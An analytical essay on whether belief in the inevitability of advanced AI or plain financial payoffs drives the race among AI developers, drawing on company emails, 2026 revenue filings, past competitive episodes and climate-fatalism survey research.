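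In 2015, OpenAI's founders saw Google as the dangerous rival. In a post published during the dispute with Musk, OpenAI wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", which implies that the rival is a foreign country. OpenAI kept its conclusion when its reason changed, as people tend to do with an excuse, so a reader might suspect that the conclusion came first. That isn't proof, because foreign competitors had improved in the meantime, and a sincere person would have updated the list of rivals too. The emails also weaken the suspicion that the appeal to China is an afterthought, because the founders were already making the same argument about Google.

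AI Now and O'Sullivan favour the financial explanation. Companies do shape their statements to attract money and staff. Before OpenAI's launch, Musk insisted on announcing much more than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion, but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. It also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk privately that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

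Financial motives explain developers' optimistic timelines better than their claim that restraint is futile. A company raising money benefits from persuading investors that AGI is near, enormously valuable and likely to reward whoever builds it first. Saying that somebody will build advanced AI regardless gives investors no reason to fund that company in particular. That claim is more useful for calming employees, regulators and the developers' own consciences.

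If these statements were meant to prevent regulation, we would expect the people who made them to oppose rules that bind every company equally. The Trump administration fits this pattern, since it cites the race as a reason to remove rules. The developers fit it less well. Altman promised in his first email to "aggressively support all regulation", though a month later he suggested delaying a letter calling for regulation until the new laboratory had got going.

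Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose safety information. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* then called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a model's release. Amodei would be unlikely to propose this if he invoked inevitability only to avoid regulation. But testing models before release doesn't by itself slow research, and a rich company can bear the cost more easily than a small competitor, so the proposal doesn't show that Anthropic wants everyone to slow down.

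Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these motives. Historians would want the minutes of the meetings where companies decided to go ahead, and would compare what the same person told investors, legislators and colleagues in the same month. They would also want to know whether companies ever tried to find out how their rivals would respond to an offer of a joint slowdown. A developer that races only because it thinks it has to should be eager to learn that it can stop. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, while most of his colleagues stayed. The clearest test would be what a developer does when its competitors slow down, but until 2026 no developer had slowed down enough to test the others much.

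Even an honest statement of a belief doesn't show that the belief caused a decision. A founder may fear Google, want to be rich, and find the science irresistible. If any one of these would have been enough, he would have made the same decision without fearing Google. People close to a decision can find its causes as hard to judge as outsiders do. By September 2017, Brockman, Sutskever, Musk and Altman had worked together on OpenAI for almost two years, and all of them called the project vital to humanity, but they still couldn't work out each other's motives. That month, during a struggle over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to the other two. They told Musk that he had shown absolute control to be extremely important to him, although he said he didn't want it. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and complained that his stated reasons for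 wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions.

### What if they were right?

The developers' best reply is that their belief was correct. If somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it was sensible to say so and plan for it, whatever else the developers hoped to gain.

The emails offer some support for the payoff explanation. In early 2016 Brockman listed the pay OpenAI had to compete with. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and Google was paying another researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Large companies had thus decided that AI talent was worth very high pay before OpenAI's founding could have alarmed them. This makes it hard to believe that AI research would have stalled if Altman had never written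 to Musk.

But the companies were bidding for people who could improve search engines, advertising and image recognition, as well as people who might one day build AGI. The high salaries show that AI was going to advance, but not how fast anyone would have pushed towards systems they considered potentially catastrophic, or how many companies would have tried. A developer that defends the belief in inevitability by citing the many companies now building frontier AI is also citing a situation its own founders helped create.

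OpenAI was founded to add one careful alternative to Google. Former OpenAI executives later founded Anthropic, and Musk and Sutskever each founded another AI company. Some of them might have done so without OpenAI, and Google might have moved just as fast without any of them. Altman could still have been right in 2015 that nobody could stop AI for good, but his decision to help found OpenAI had some effect on how many companies were racing to build it a decade later.

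## Market and state behaviour: would the race go on without the belief?

Spending is harder to fake than a stated motive. If payoffs alone drive the race, companies should invest heavily even when no rival is close, and their spending should rise and fall with revenue. If beliefs about rivals drive it, companies should change their launch dates, test periods and budgets when they hear news about a rival, even if the news is false.

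### How much money there is

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) puts its revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. American rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but not of figures for part of a year, so the figures for 2026 are much less certain:

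| | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, audit required |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Share filing, no audit required |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company report, no audit required |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | An unnamed person, no published accounts |
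| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | The companies' own forecasts |

Anthropic's third-quarter figure is from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), and OpenAI's is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also reports that the two companies have counted revenue differently. The spending forecasts are from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which collected them at the end of October.

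Both developers also publicise an annualised figure, which scales recent business up to a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Axios had put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion in September, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter's revenue of $10 billion.

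Anthropic comes close to breaking even on its operations. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year, but an operating loss of only $0.7 billion. About $72 billion of the net loss is an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter alone was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026).

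By the end of September, 11,900 customers were each bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from about 1,500 nine months earlier. This growth is good evidence for the payoff explanation, because a company could want such a business without believing that AI is inevitable.

AI companies have spent ahead of their revenue. In 2023 Anthropic earned $41 million and had an operating loss of $551 million, so it spent about $14 for every dollar it took in. It has now committed to about $900 billion of computing, or 11 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade, or 15 times its own. Spending on this scale is based on expected revenue, which is already a belief about the future.

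Some of the cloud revenue that makes the race appear to pay off comes from other companies in the race. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Some of this money comes from AI developers, since Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing. If Anthropic buys more computing because it is racing, Amazon's sales rise, and Amazon can cite them as a reason to build more data centres.

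The four large companies spent $207 billion on equipment and buildings in that quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they generated. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a day, which suggests that many investors thought the spending had exceeded its likely returns. Yet the companies barely changed their plans. Meta raised the low end of its spending forecast by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late.

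This is limited evidence, because the companies issued those forecasts with their results, before share prices fell. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, already plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

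### Why revenue doesn't explain the speed

A company can have a strong reason to build something without having a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer expects steady profits from its next model and values money a year from now about 9% less than money today. If it releases the model now, it has a 15% chance of an accident that destroys the company. A year of safety work would remove that risk. With no rivals, it should wait, because waiting lowers the expected value of its profits by about 9%, while releasing now lowers it by 15%.

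Now suppose a rival is working on a similar model and will permanently take half of the developer's customers if it releases first. If the rival doesn't wait, the developer keeps about 45% of the original value by waiting and 85% by rushing, so the developer rushes. The customers, the technology and the danger are the same as before, and only the rival's expected behaviour has changed.

AI customers seem to switch quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the share filing, attributes the slowdown mainly to unpopular Anthropic models and stronger competition from OpenAI, although some people blame the summer season. OpenAI earned more after launching GPT-6 in September, then stalled when GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations matter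 over a wider range of risks when rivals can harm each other this much.

Business Standard reports that Google's AI answers are taking users away from its ordinary search pages, where it earns most of its advertising money. Growth in search revenue fell from 19% to 12% between the first and third quarters. Google would have little reason to undermine its best product this fast if it had no rivals, but it does have a reason if it expects users to get their answers from a competitor otherwise.

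Payoffs can explain some of the hurry even without rivals, because companies must pay for the computing they have committed to buy. If OpenAI pays its $750 billion evenly over four years, it will owe almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present annualised revenue, so it would need to grow quickly even if every competitor closed. But OpenAI signed those contracts because it expected enormous demand, and probably also because it expected others to take the chips if it didn't. If so, its expectations about rivals helped create financial obligations that it must meet even if those expectations change.

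### Google after ChatGPT

Google's behaviour when it had the lead is the best natural test of the payoff explanation. It had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times, which reported in January 2023 that Google planned to speed up its reviews of new products and reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March.

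Google had the money, the researchers and most of the technology well before its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it hurried only after that release. We would expect this if beliefs about rivals determine how fast companies move. The hurry also affected safety, since Google had previously said it was cautious partly because a chatbot's mistakes could damage its reputation.

However, ChatGPT also showed that tens of millions of people wanted to use a chatbot. Google's managers learned at the same moment that a competitor was ahead of them and that the market was much bigger than they had thought. Even a monopolist would have responded to the discovery of a bigger market, though perhaps not within ten weeks.

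### American companies after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, and anybody could download it. This case separates the explanations slightly better, because the release did not clearly make leading look more profitable. If a small company could match the leaders and give its model away, leading might be worth less than investors had assumed. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

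The developers didn't slow down. Sam Altman wrote that day that it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". According to *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. The largest technology companies kept to their spending plans and later raised them.

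Altman admitted quite directly that a rival's success changed a launch date, but it isn't clear which one. OpenAI released a small reasoning model four days after his remark, but it had promised in December to do so at about the end of January. The spending also has another explanation. If AI becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total demand for computing rises, as Microsoft's chief executive argued at the time.

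Part of the alarm came from a misunderstanding. Many reports said that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million, but the company had given that figure for the final training run of an earlier model, excluding previous research and the purchase of chips. Investors reacted to an exaggerated account of how cheaply a rival could compete, though R1 was nearly as good as people said. Nobody outside the American companies knows whether their executives believed the low figure, or would have acted differently if they hadn't.

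### Shorter tests and lower prices

Shortened safety tests would be stronger evidence than changed launch dates, because they show a company accepting more danger. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet its May launch date, which was the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine models, down from months, and that people involved attributed this to competition.

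That same month OpenAI said in its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had actually changed, and to announce any relaxation publicly. Companies have no such procedure for deciding to speed up development, but under this policy a rumour alone shouldn't be enough to relax the requirements.

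In 2026 OpenAI responded to Anthropic's success partly with what the Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts" and more attention to agents, which carry out tasks for customers. Ordinary competition explains this without any belief about advanced AI, since companies in other industries also cut prices when they lose customers. Anthropic's policy change in February, which it justified by its rivals' behaviour, is better evidence of such a belief. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share filing that the company still won't slow down alone. Umoh (2026) likewise notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September depend on coordination across the industry.

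None of these cases provides good evidence that a company shortened a safety test because of false news about a rival. Such a case would be the closest parallel in AI to the missile gap. It would be hard to find, because a company that discovered it had rushed for no reason would be unlikely to say so.

### Military demand

Arbel and Tokson point out that both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine already have drones that can find and attack a target without a human's permission. An army that is losing soldiers has an obvious reason to want such weapons, whatever it thinks about the future of AI. But these drones don't need anything close to human-level intelligence, so they explain military interest in AI better than they explain a race to build AGI.

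Military contracts have been a small source of income for developers so far. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the four contracts are worth less than a week of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on autonomous weapons is much larger, and some of it is secret, but most of that money goes to other companies.

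Military competition may affect the race more through policy. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into many of their systems. He said that in military AI "speed wins", and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. Few officials have accepted a danger so openly because of a race. But he was making a general claim about competition, not responding to a particular Chinese weapon.

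The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", called for less regulation on the same grounds. Lobbyists also used competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. So the argument doesn't always persuade lawmakers, even though both parties say they want to beat China.

### What China is trying to build

American officials who say that China will build AGI regardless are making a claim about China's intentions, and the public evidence on those intentions is mixed. Most of that evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it may not describe Chinese policy at the end of 2026.

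China's government has emphasised wide use of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August, China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into factories, research, health care and public services. The plan sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no comparable target for building AGI or superintelligence, which fits the doubts Rendall and colleagues expressed in 2026 about whether China is racing to build them.

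Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The inevitability belief therefore exists in China too, at least among executives, who have the same reasons as American executives to impress investors and recruits.

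The behaviour of Chinese companies is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so that they could train their own models on the answers. This shows that they want models as good as the American ones. But copying is also the cheapest way to make a useful product, so a company with no interest in superintelligence might do the same.

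A government can also change its priorities faster than it can build data centres. But if Chinese leaders are still mainly interested in applications, American talk of dominance hasn't yet set off the loop that Werner feared in 2024.

### If knowledge leaks

Arbel and Tokson argue that the payoff from winning is smaller than the racers think, because knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI overtook Google with a design that Google had published. DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on models that Meta had made free to download. Knowledge also spreads when companies hire away each other's researchers, and through the copying and theft that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

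Sometimes a rival needs only to learn that a method works. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about how the model was made. But the release showed competitors that giving a model more time to think worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI's success also moved the contest from buying chips, where the Americans were ahead, to improving methods, where a smaller Chinese company could compete.

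If leaders pull their followers along like this, racing gives them only a short lead. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few companies and countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that nobody can download, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people. Arbel and Tokson also expect the market to stay competitive because customers can easily switch models.

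The argument also counts against the claim that one developer's restraint changes nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower is four months behind and keeps up by copying, but would advance at only half the leader's speed alone. If the leader stops for a year, the follower catches up in four months and makes four months' worth of progress in the other eight. The most advanced model in the world has then moved forward by four months' worth of progress instead of twelve. Losing its lead is a good reason for the leader not to pause, but it can't say that pausing would achieve nothing.

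The more easily knowledge leaks from a leader to its competitors, the more the leader's restraint slows everyone else. But the American industry has several leaders at about the same level, so, as with the five teams in the invention example, this applies better to all of them acting together than to any one of them.

### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

The usual reply is that AI may soon speed up AI research. A four-month lead means little at today's pace. But if the leader's AI made its research ten times faster, the leader would make more than three years' worth of progress at the old rate in the four months before the follower reached the same stage. The leader might also keep its best models to itself, leaving competitors fewer products to copy.

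Arbel and Tokson doubt this. They expect each improvement to be harder than the last, and chips and electricity to limit how fast anyone can progress. A follower would then catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. They overstate China's growth in generating capacity, saying it added more in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total. That is still far more than the United States added, so their point about electricity holds.

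Their reply holds only if diminishing returns arrive soon enough. If the leader's research stayed ten times faster for even a year, the leader could accomplish a great deal before anyone caught up. A temporary lead can also have permanent effects, although Arbel and Tokson point out that to make the lead itself permanent, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Politicians who talk about winning rarely say which of these they mean.

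Anthropic, at least, is planning for the faster outcome. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that its main plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A later version of the filing says the company may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic says none of its current models has crossed that threshold, but warns that development could outrun its ability to make the models safe. A developer that believes all this would hurry even if AI had no customers yet, and would have the most reason to hurry when it thinks hurrying is most dangerous.

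### Beliefs inside the payoffs

The evidence rules out the simplest versions of both explanations. AI earns too much money for talk alone to explain the race, and Google's behaviour before 2022 shows that a large potential market is not enough to make a company hurry. Arbel and Tokson think that without the idea of a national race, companies would still compete and AI would still advance, but developers would take more time over safety. Their view fits the evidence, though nobody has observed an AI industry without that idea.

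Spending also can't show which explanation is right, because the payoff a company expects already depends on its beliefs. Suppose a company pays $10 billion to speed up a project by a year. It may think being first is worth $100 billion and hurrying raises its chance of being first by 10 percentage points. Or it may think being first is worth only $20 billion but hurrying raises the chance by 50 points, because a rival is right behind it. Its accounts look the same in both cases, but news that the rival had stopped would change its decision much more in the second case.

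To separate the effect of a company's beliefs about its rivals from the effect of market incentives, researchers need an event that changes only those beliefs. A model release is unsuitable because it also reveals what is possible and what people will buy. A false report about a rival would be better, if historians could see what the company did before it learned the truth. A slowdown that rivals could verify would also be better, although it would give them a new reason to hurry, because the slower company's customers would be easier to win.

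## Climate research on fatalism, and the same questions asked about AI

Climate researchers can come close to changing what ordinary people believe about each other while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do with AI companies' beliefs about their rivals. They survey thousands of people, tell a random selection what everyone else thinks, and compare that group with people who were told nothing. They have also studied the belief that nobody can stop climate change, which closely resembles the inevitability belief.

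### Fatalism and inaction

In two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address it. People who saw climate change as a danger were generally more likely to act, but fatalism affected this link, so a worried person who sees no hope may still do little.

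These results are only correlations. Fatalism may discourage people from acting, but someone who doesn't want to give up their car may also find it convenient to believe that doing so would be pointless. Executives who say that restraint is futile may find that belief convenient too.

Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, collected 12 arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change while admitting it is real. They drew up the first list themselves, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from four countries. One group of arguments, which they call "surrender", includes the claim that society could never change enough and "doomism", the claim that it is already too late. The claim that society could never change enough resembles the inevitability belief. Doomism is more like the belief that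 AI is bound to destroy humanity, a belief Amodei called self-fulfilling.

The "free rider" excuse, from another group, is an even closer match. The president of the Australian Young Liberals argued that if his country stopped emitting altogether, others "would simply increase their emissions". Developers make the same argument about AI models.

Lamb and colleagues accept that such arguments often contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. They didn't measure how often people use them or whether hearing them makes anyone less willing to act. Their work shows that the argument from futility is common well beyond AI, but not that it does any damage.

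### What people think other people want

People who aren't fatalists may still hold back because they think hardly anyone else will join in. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk used their Global Climate Change Survey to investigate whether such pessimism is justified. The survey drew on nearly 130,000 interviews in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked people if they would be "willing to contribute 1% of your household income every month" to fight global warming, and then how many out of 100 other respondents in the same country they thought would contribute at least that much.

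Worldwide, 69% said they would pay, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others would. According to Our World in Data, people guessed too low in every country. This is a perception gap, a difference between what people in a group think and what they believe the group thinks. The four economists told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that a majority was willing to pay in 114 of the 125 countries. In 110 countries, however, most people thought fewer than half of their fellow citizens would. The economists consider this gap harmful because people tend to contribute more when they believe others are contributing too.

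Saying yes to an interviewer didn't commit anyone to paying, though. If many of the 69% wouldn't really pay, the average guess of 43% might be a better forecast of people's behaviour than their own answers. The same economists tried to address this problem in a US study, *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024). They paid people for accurate guesses about what others had said. They also asked people to guess how much others had donated when real money was at stake, and those guesses were also too low.

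Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* that people also tend to underestimate large percentages of any kind. This probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. If people were only shifting their guesses from the true figure of 69% towards the middle, the average guess should still have been above 50%.

American opinion on specific policies shows a gap of about the same size. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 adults what percentage of Americans supported each of four policies and what percentage were at least somewhat concerned about climate change. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year, which had described the policies in the same words:

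| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax, returned to the public as tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Support renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a requirement for 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

On each question, 79% to 88% of people guessed too low. The average error was roughly 0.9 to 1.5 times the typical spread of the guesses, which is very large for a survey of this kind. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but both were far off, as were people in every state. People who followed conservative news made bigger errors, although the news may not be the cause.

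Sparkman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which many congressional staff underestimated support in their own districts for limits on carbon pollution. Such errors by staff may matter more for AI than the public's errors do, since a small number of officials and executives make the main decisions.

The most recent survey gives reason not to read too much into any one of these numbers. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026), Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries during 2025. It asked whether climate change would be a "very serious threat", a "somewhat serious threat" or "not a threat at all" to their country over the next two decades, and then how "most people" in the country saw it. In the United States, 51% called the threat very serious, but only 10% thought that most people did. Across high-income countries, the figures were 49% and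 20%. In China, fewer people called the threat very serious (23%) than thought that most people did (29%).

These figures overstate how mistaken people are. If 49% of a population sees a very serious threat, somebody who says that most people don't see one is right. The gap also disappears if "somewhat serious" answers are included. On that measure, 71% of Americans saw a threat and 74% thought most others did. So Americans seem to recognise that other people are concerned, but to underestimate how strongly.

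The choice of question can even reverse a country's ranking. Britain has one of the widest gaps in Gallup's survey, at 38 percentage points, but when Geiger and colleagues compared 55 countries on the question about giving up 1% of income, Britain had the narrowest. Anyone who claims that AI developers misjudge each other's willingness to slow down would therefore have to specify what those developers are willing to do and what they would give up to do it.

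### Telling people the truth

Andre and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn they were wrong. They randomly divided 6,000 American adults into three groups. They told one group that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and another that 79% think people should. The third group heard neither figure. Everyone then decided how to split $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decisions of 25 randomly chosen people.

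The first figure raised average donations by $12, or 4.7%, and the second by $16, or 6.3%. Both also increased support for climate policies. Because people were randomly assigned to hear the figures, these increases are effects of the information, unlike the correlations between fatalism and inaction. The effects were strongest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous. People who didn't believe that humans cause climate change normally gave $142 less than those who did, and hearing the first figure reduced that difference by 27%.

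Andre and colleagues think mistaken beliefs could hold Americans in an "equilibrium with low climate engagement". Each person would do little because others seem not to care, and their inaction would confirm everyone else's pessimism. The belief that AI competition is inevitable is supposed to create the same kind of trap.

Their numbers suggest a much weaker loop, however. On average, people had guessed that 61% of Americans thought one should fight global warming, so learning the true figure of 79% corrected an error of 18 points. If a correction that large raises donations by only 6%, the extra donations will hardly change what anybody believes about other people, and the loop will soon die out. The donations therefore suggest that the false belief makes the problem only slightly worse. There could still be a trap in other kinds of climate action, because people may be more responsive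 when they decide whether to join a protest or support a candidate.

A similar correction had even less effect in a study by Geiger and colleagues. They surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries, who underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believe that climate change is at least partly human-caused. The average underestimate ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then gave the true figure to randomly selected participants who held this belief themselves. Learning the figure made them slightly more willing to express their opinion, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, though this effect is uncertain. It had no detectable effect on their willingness to change how they lived, their support for government action, or their confidence that citizens acting together could make a difference.

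In a small follow-up in Brazil, people who saw the true figure gave estimates about 11 points higher than those who didn't, which suggests that people hadn't ignored or disbelieved the message. They seem to have changed their minds about other people without changing their own plans.

The two teams may have got different results because they corrected different beliefs. Andre and colleagues told people what others were doing, or thought everyone should do. Geiger and colleagues told people only what others thought caused climate change. Someone who learns that his neighbours accept climate science still doesn't know whether they would give up flying. The results may also differ because Geiger and colleagues tested the correction only on believers, while the effect in the American experiment was strongest among doubters.

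If the first explanation is right, public warnings about AI may do little to slow the race. Executives at several frontier developers have said for years that AI could be catastrophic, but a rival can believe them and still not know whether those developers would slow down.

Hopeful messages don't reliably help either. The psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that people who read good news about carbon emissions were less motivated to act than people who read bad news, apparently because the good news left them less worried. But news that a problem is shrinking can make effort seem unnecessary, and it doesn't directly contradict fatalism the way news that people could solve the problem if they tried does.

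In the largest comparison, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. At most, they raised belief in climate change by 2.3% and support for climate policies by 2.6%. A gloomy message increased willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1%, by far the biggest effect. None of the 11 got participants to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and several made them do less.

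Across these experiments, people changed what they said more readily than what they did, and the change was smallest when acting took effort. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow AI by correcting beliefs, because slowing down is expensive. Lloyd's Register Foundation also notes that there is too little research on how long such changes in behaviour last.

### The same questions about AI

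Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development in exchange for more safety. In a 2025 Gallup poll, four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while about one in ten wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute reported later that year that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for such limits, but its result is in line with Gallup's.

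About four in five of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can consistently want both this and slower development, but they might stop supporting slower development if they heard that China was about to take the lead. These polls therefore can't show whether the public would support going slower while a rival raced.

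Katja Grace and her colleagues avoided this difficulty in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

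This result is evidence against the claim that the inevitability belief is what prevents a slowdown. Respondents didn't have to worry about being overtaken, yet only about a third wanted to slow down, so the belief wasn't suppressing a wish to slow down among the rest. But most of these researchers didn't work for frontier developers, and they answered nearly three years before the incidents and pauses of 2026, so their views may have changed. By contrast, Hassabis and Amodei, two of the people with the most influence over the pace of development, said at Davos that they would favour a pause if everybody paused.

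Pew Research Center came closer to measuring fatalism in 2024, when it asked Americans how much control they had over whether AI was used in their own lives. About six in ten members of the public said they had little or none, as did slightly under half of the AI experts Pew surveyed. But a person who feels powerless to avoid chatbots at work or at the bank may still believe that governments could stop anyone from building superintelligence.

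AI researchers have at least once greatly overestimated their peers' faith in building larger models. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked more than 300 language technology researchers whether larger versions of existing methods, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but on average the researchers guessed that 47% would. A young researcher who shared this false impression might have joined the rush to build larger models because everyone else seemed convinced. However, the survey question was about what would work, not whether anyone wanted to slow down.

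Sparkman and colleagues write that people's perception of public opinion can lag behind actual opinion by decades, especially when opinion has changed recently and the law hasn't caught up. This is a reason to expect similar errors about pacing, since views about AI may have changed quickly in 2026 and few laws yet reflect any change.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how different messages about an AI arms race affected the views of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that leading analysts believed such a race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist argument for investing heavily, others a warning that the race could end in disaster, and others an appeal to the common interests of humanity. The messages made little difference, except that the warning reduced support for spending more on military AI. Many participants wanted the United States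 both to invest more and to cooperate with China.

Every participant read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how that belief affected them. Researchers could test this directly by telling only some participants that the race was under way, or that nobody could stop it, and then asking all of them how fast their own country should go.

It would be more useful still to ask the staff of frontier developers three questions. Will somebody build advanced AI within ten years even if your company stops? Would you want your company to slow down if its main competitors verifiably did the same? What percentage of your colleagues, and of your competitors' staff, would answer yes to the second question? If most said yes to the second question but guessed that few others would, the industry would have a perception gap like the one in climate policy. If most said no, correcting their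 beliefs about each other would make things worse, because it would show them that most of their peers didn't want to slow down.

### How far climate is a guide

The climate evidence applies best to ordinary citizens. Someone who thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to write to a legislator or join a campaign, just as a climate fatalist has little reason to insulate his house. If the link between fatalism and inaction is causal, talk of inevitability could weaken public pressure for AI rules even if it had no direct effect on developers.

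A motorist who thinks warming is unstoppable avoids a sacrifice by continuing to drive, and a developer who thinks advanced AI is unstoppable avoids one by continuing to build. But the developer may also gain a great deal by getting there first, so the belief gives developers a reason to do more, whereas the motorist gains nothing by driving faster. Climate surveys can't show how strong that extra motive is, because climate fatalists don't have it.

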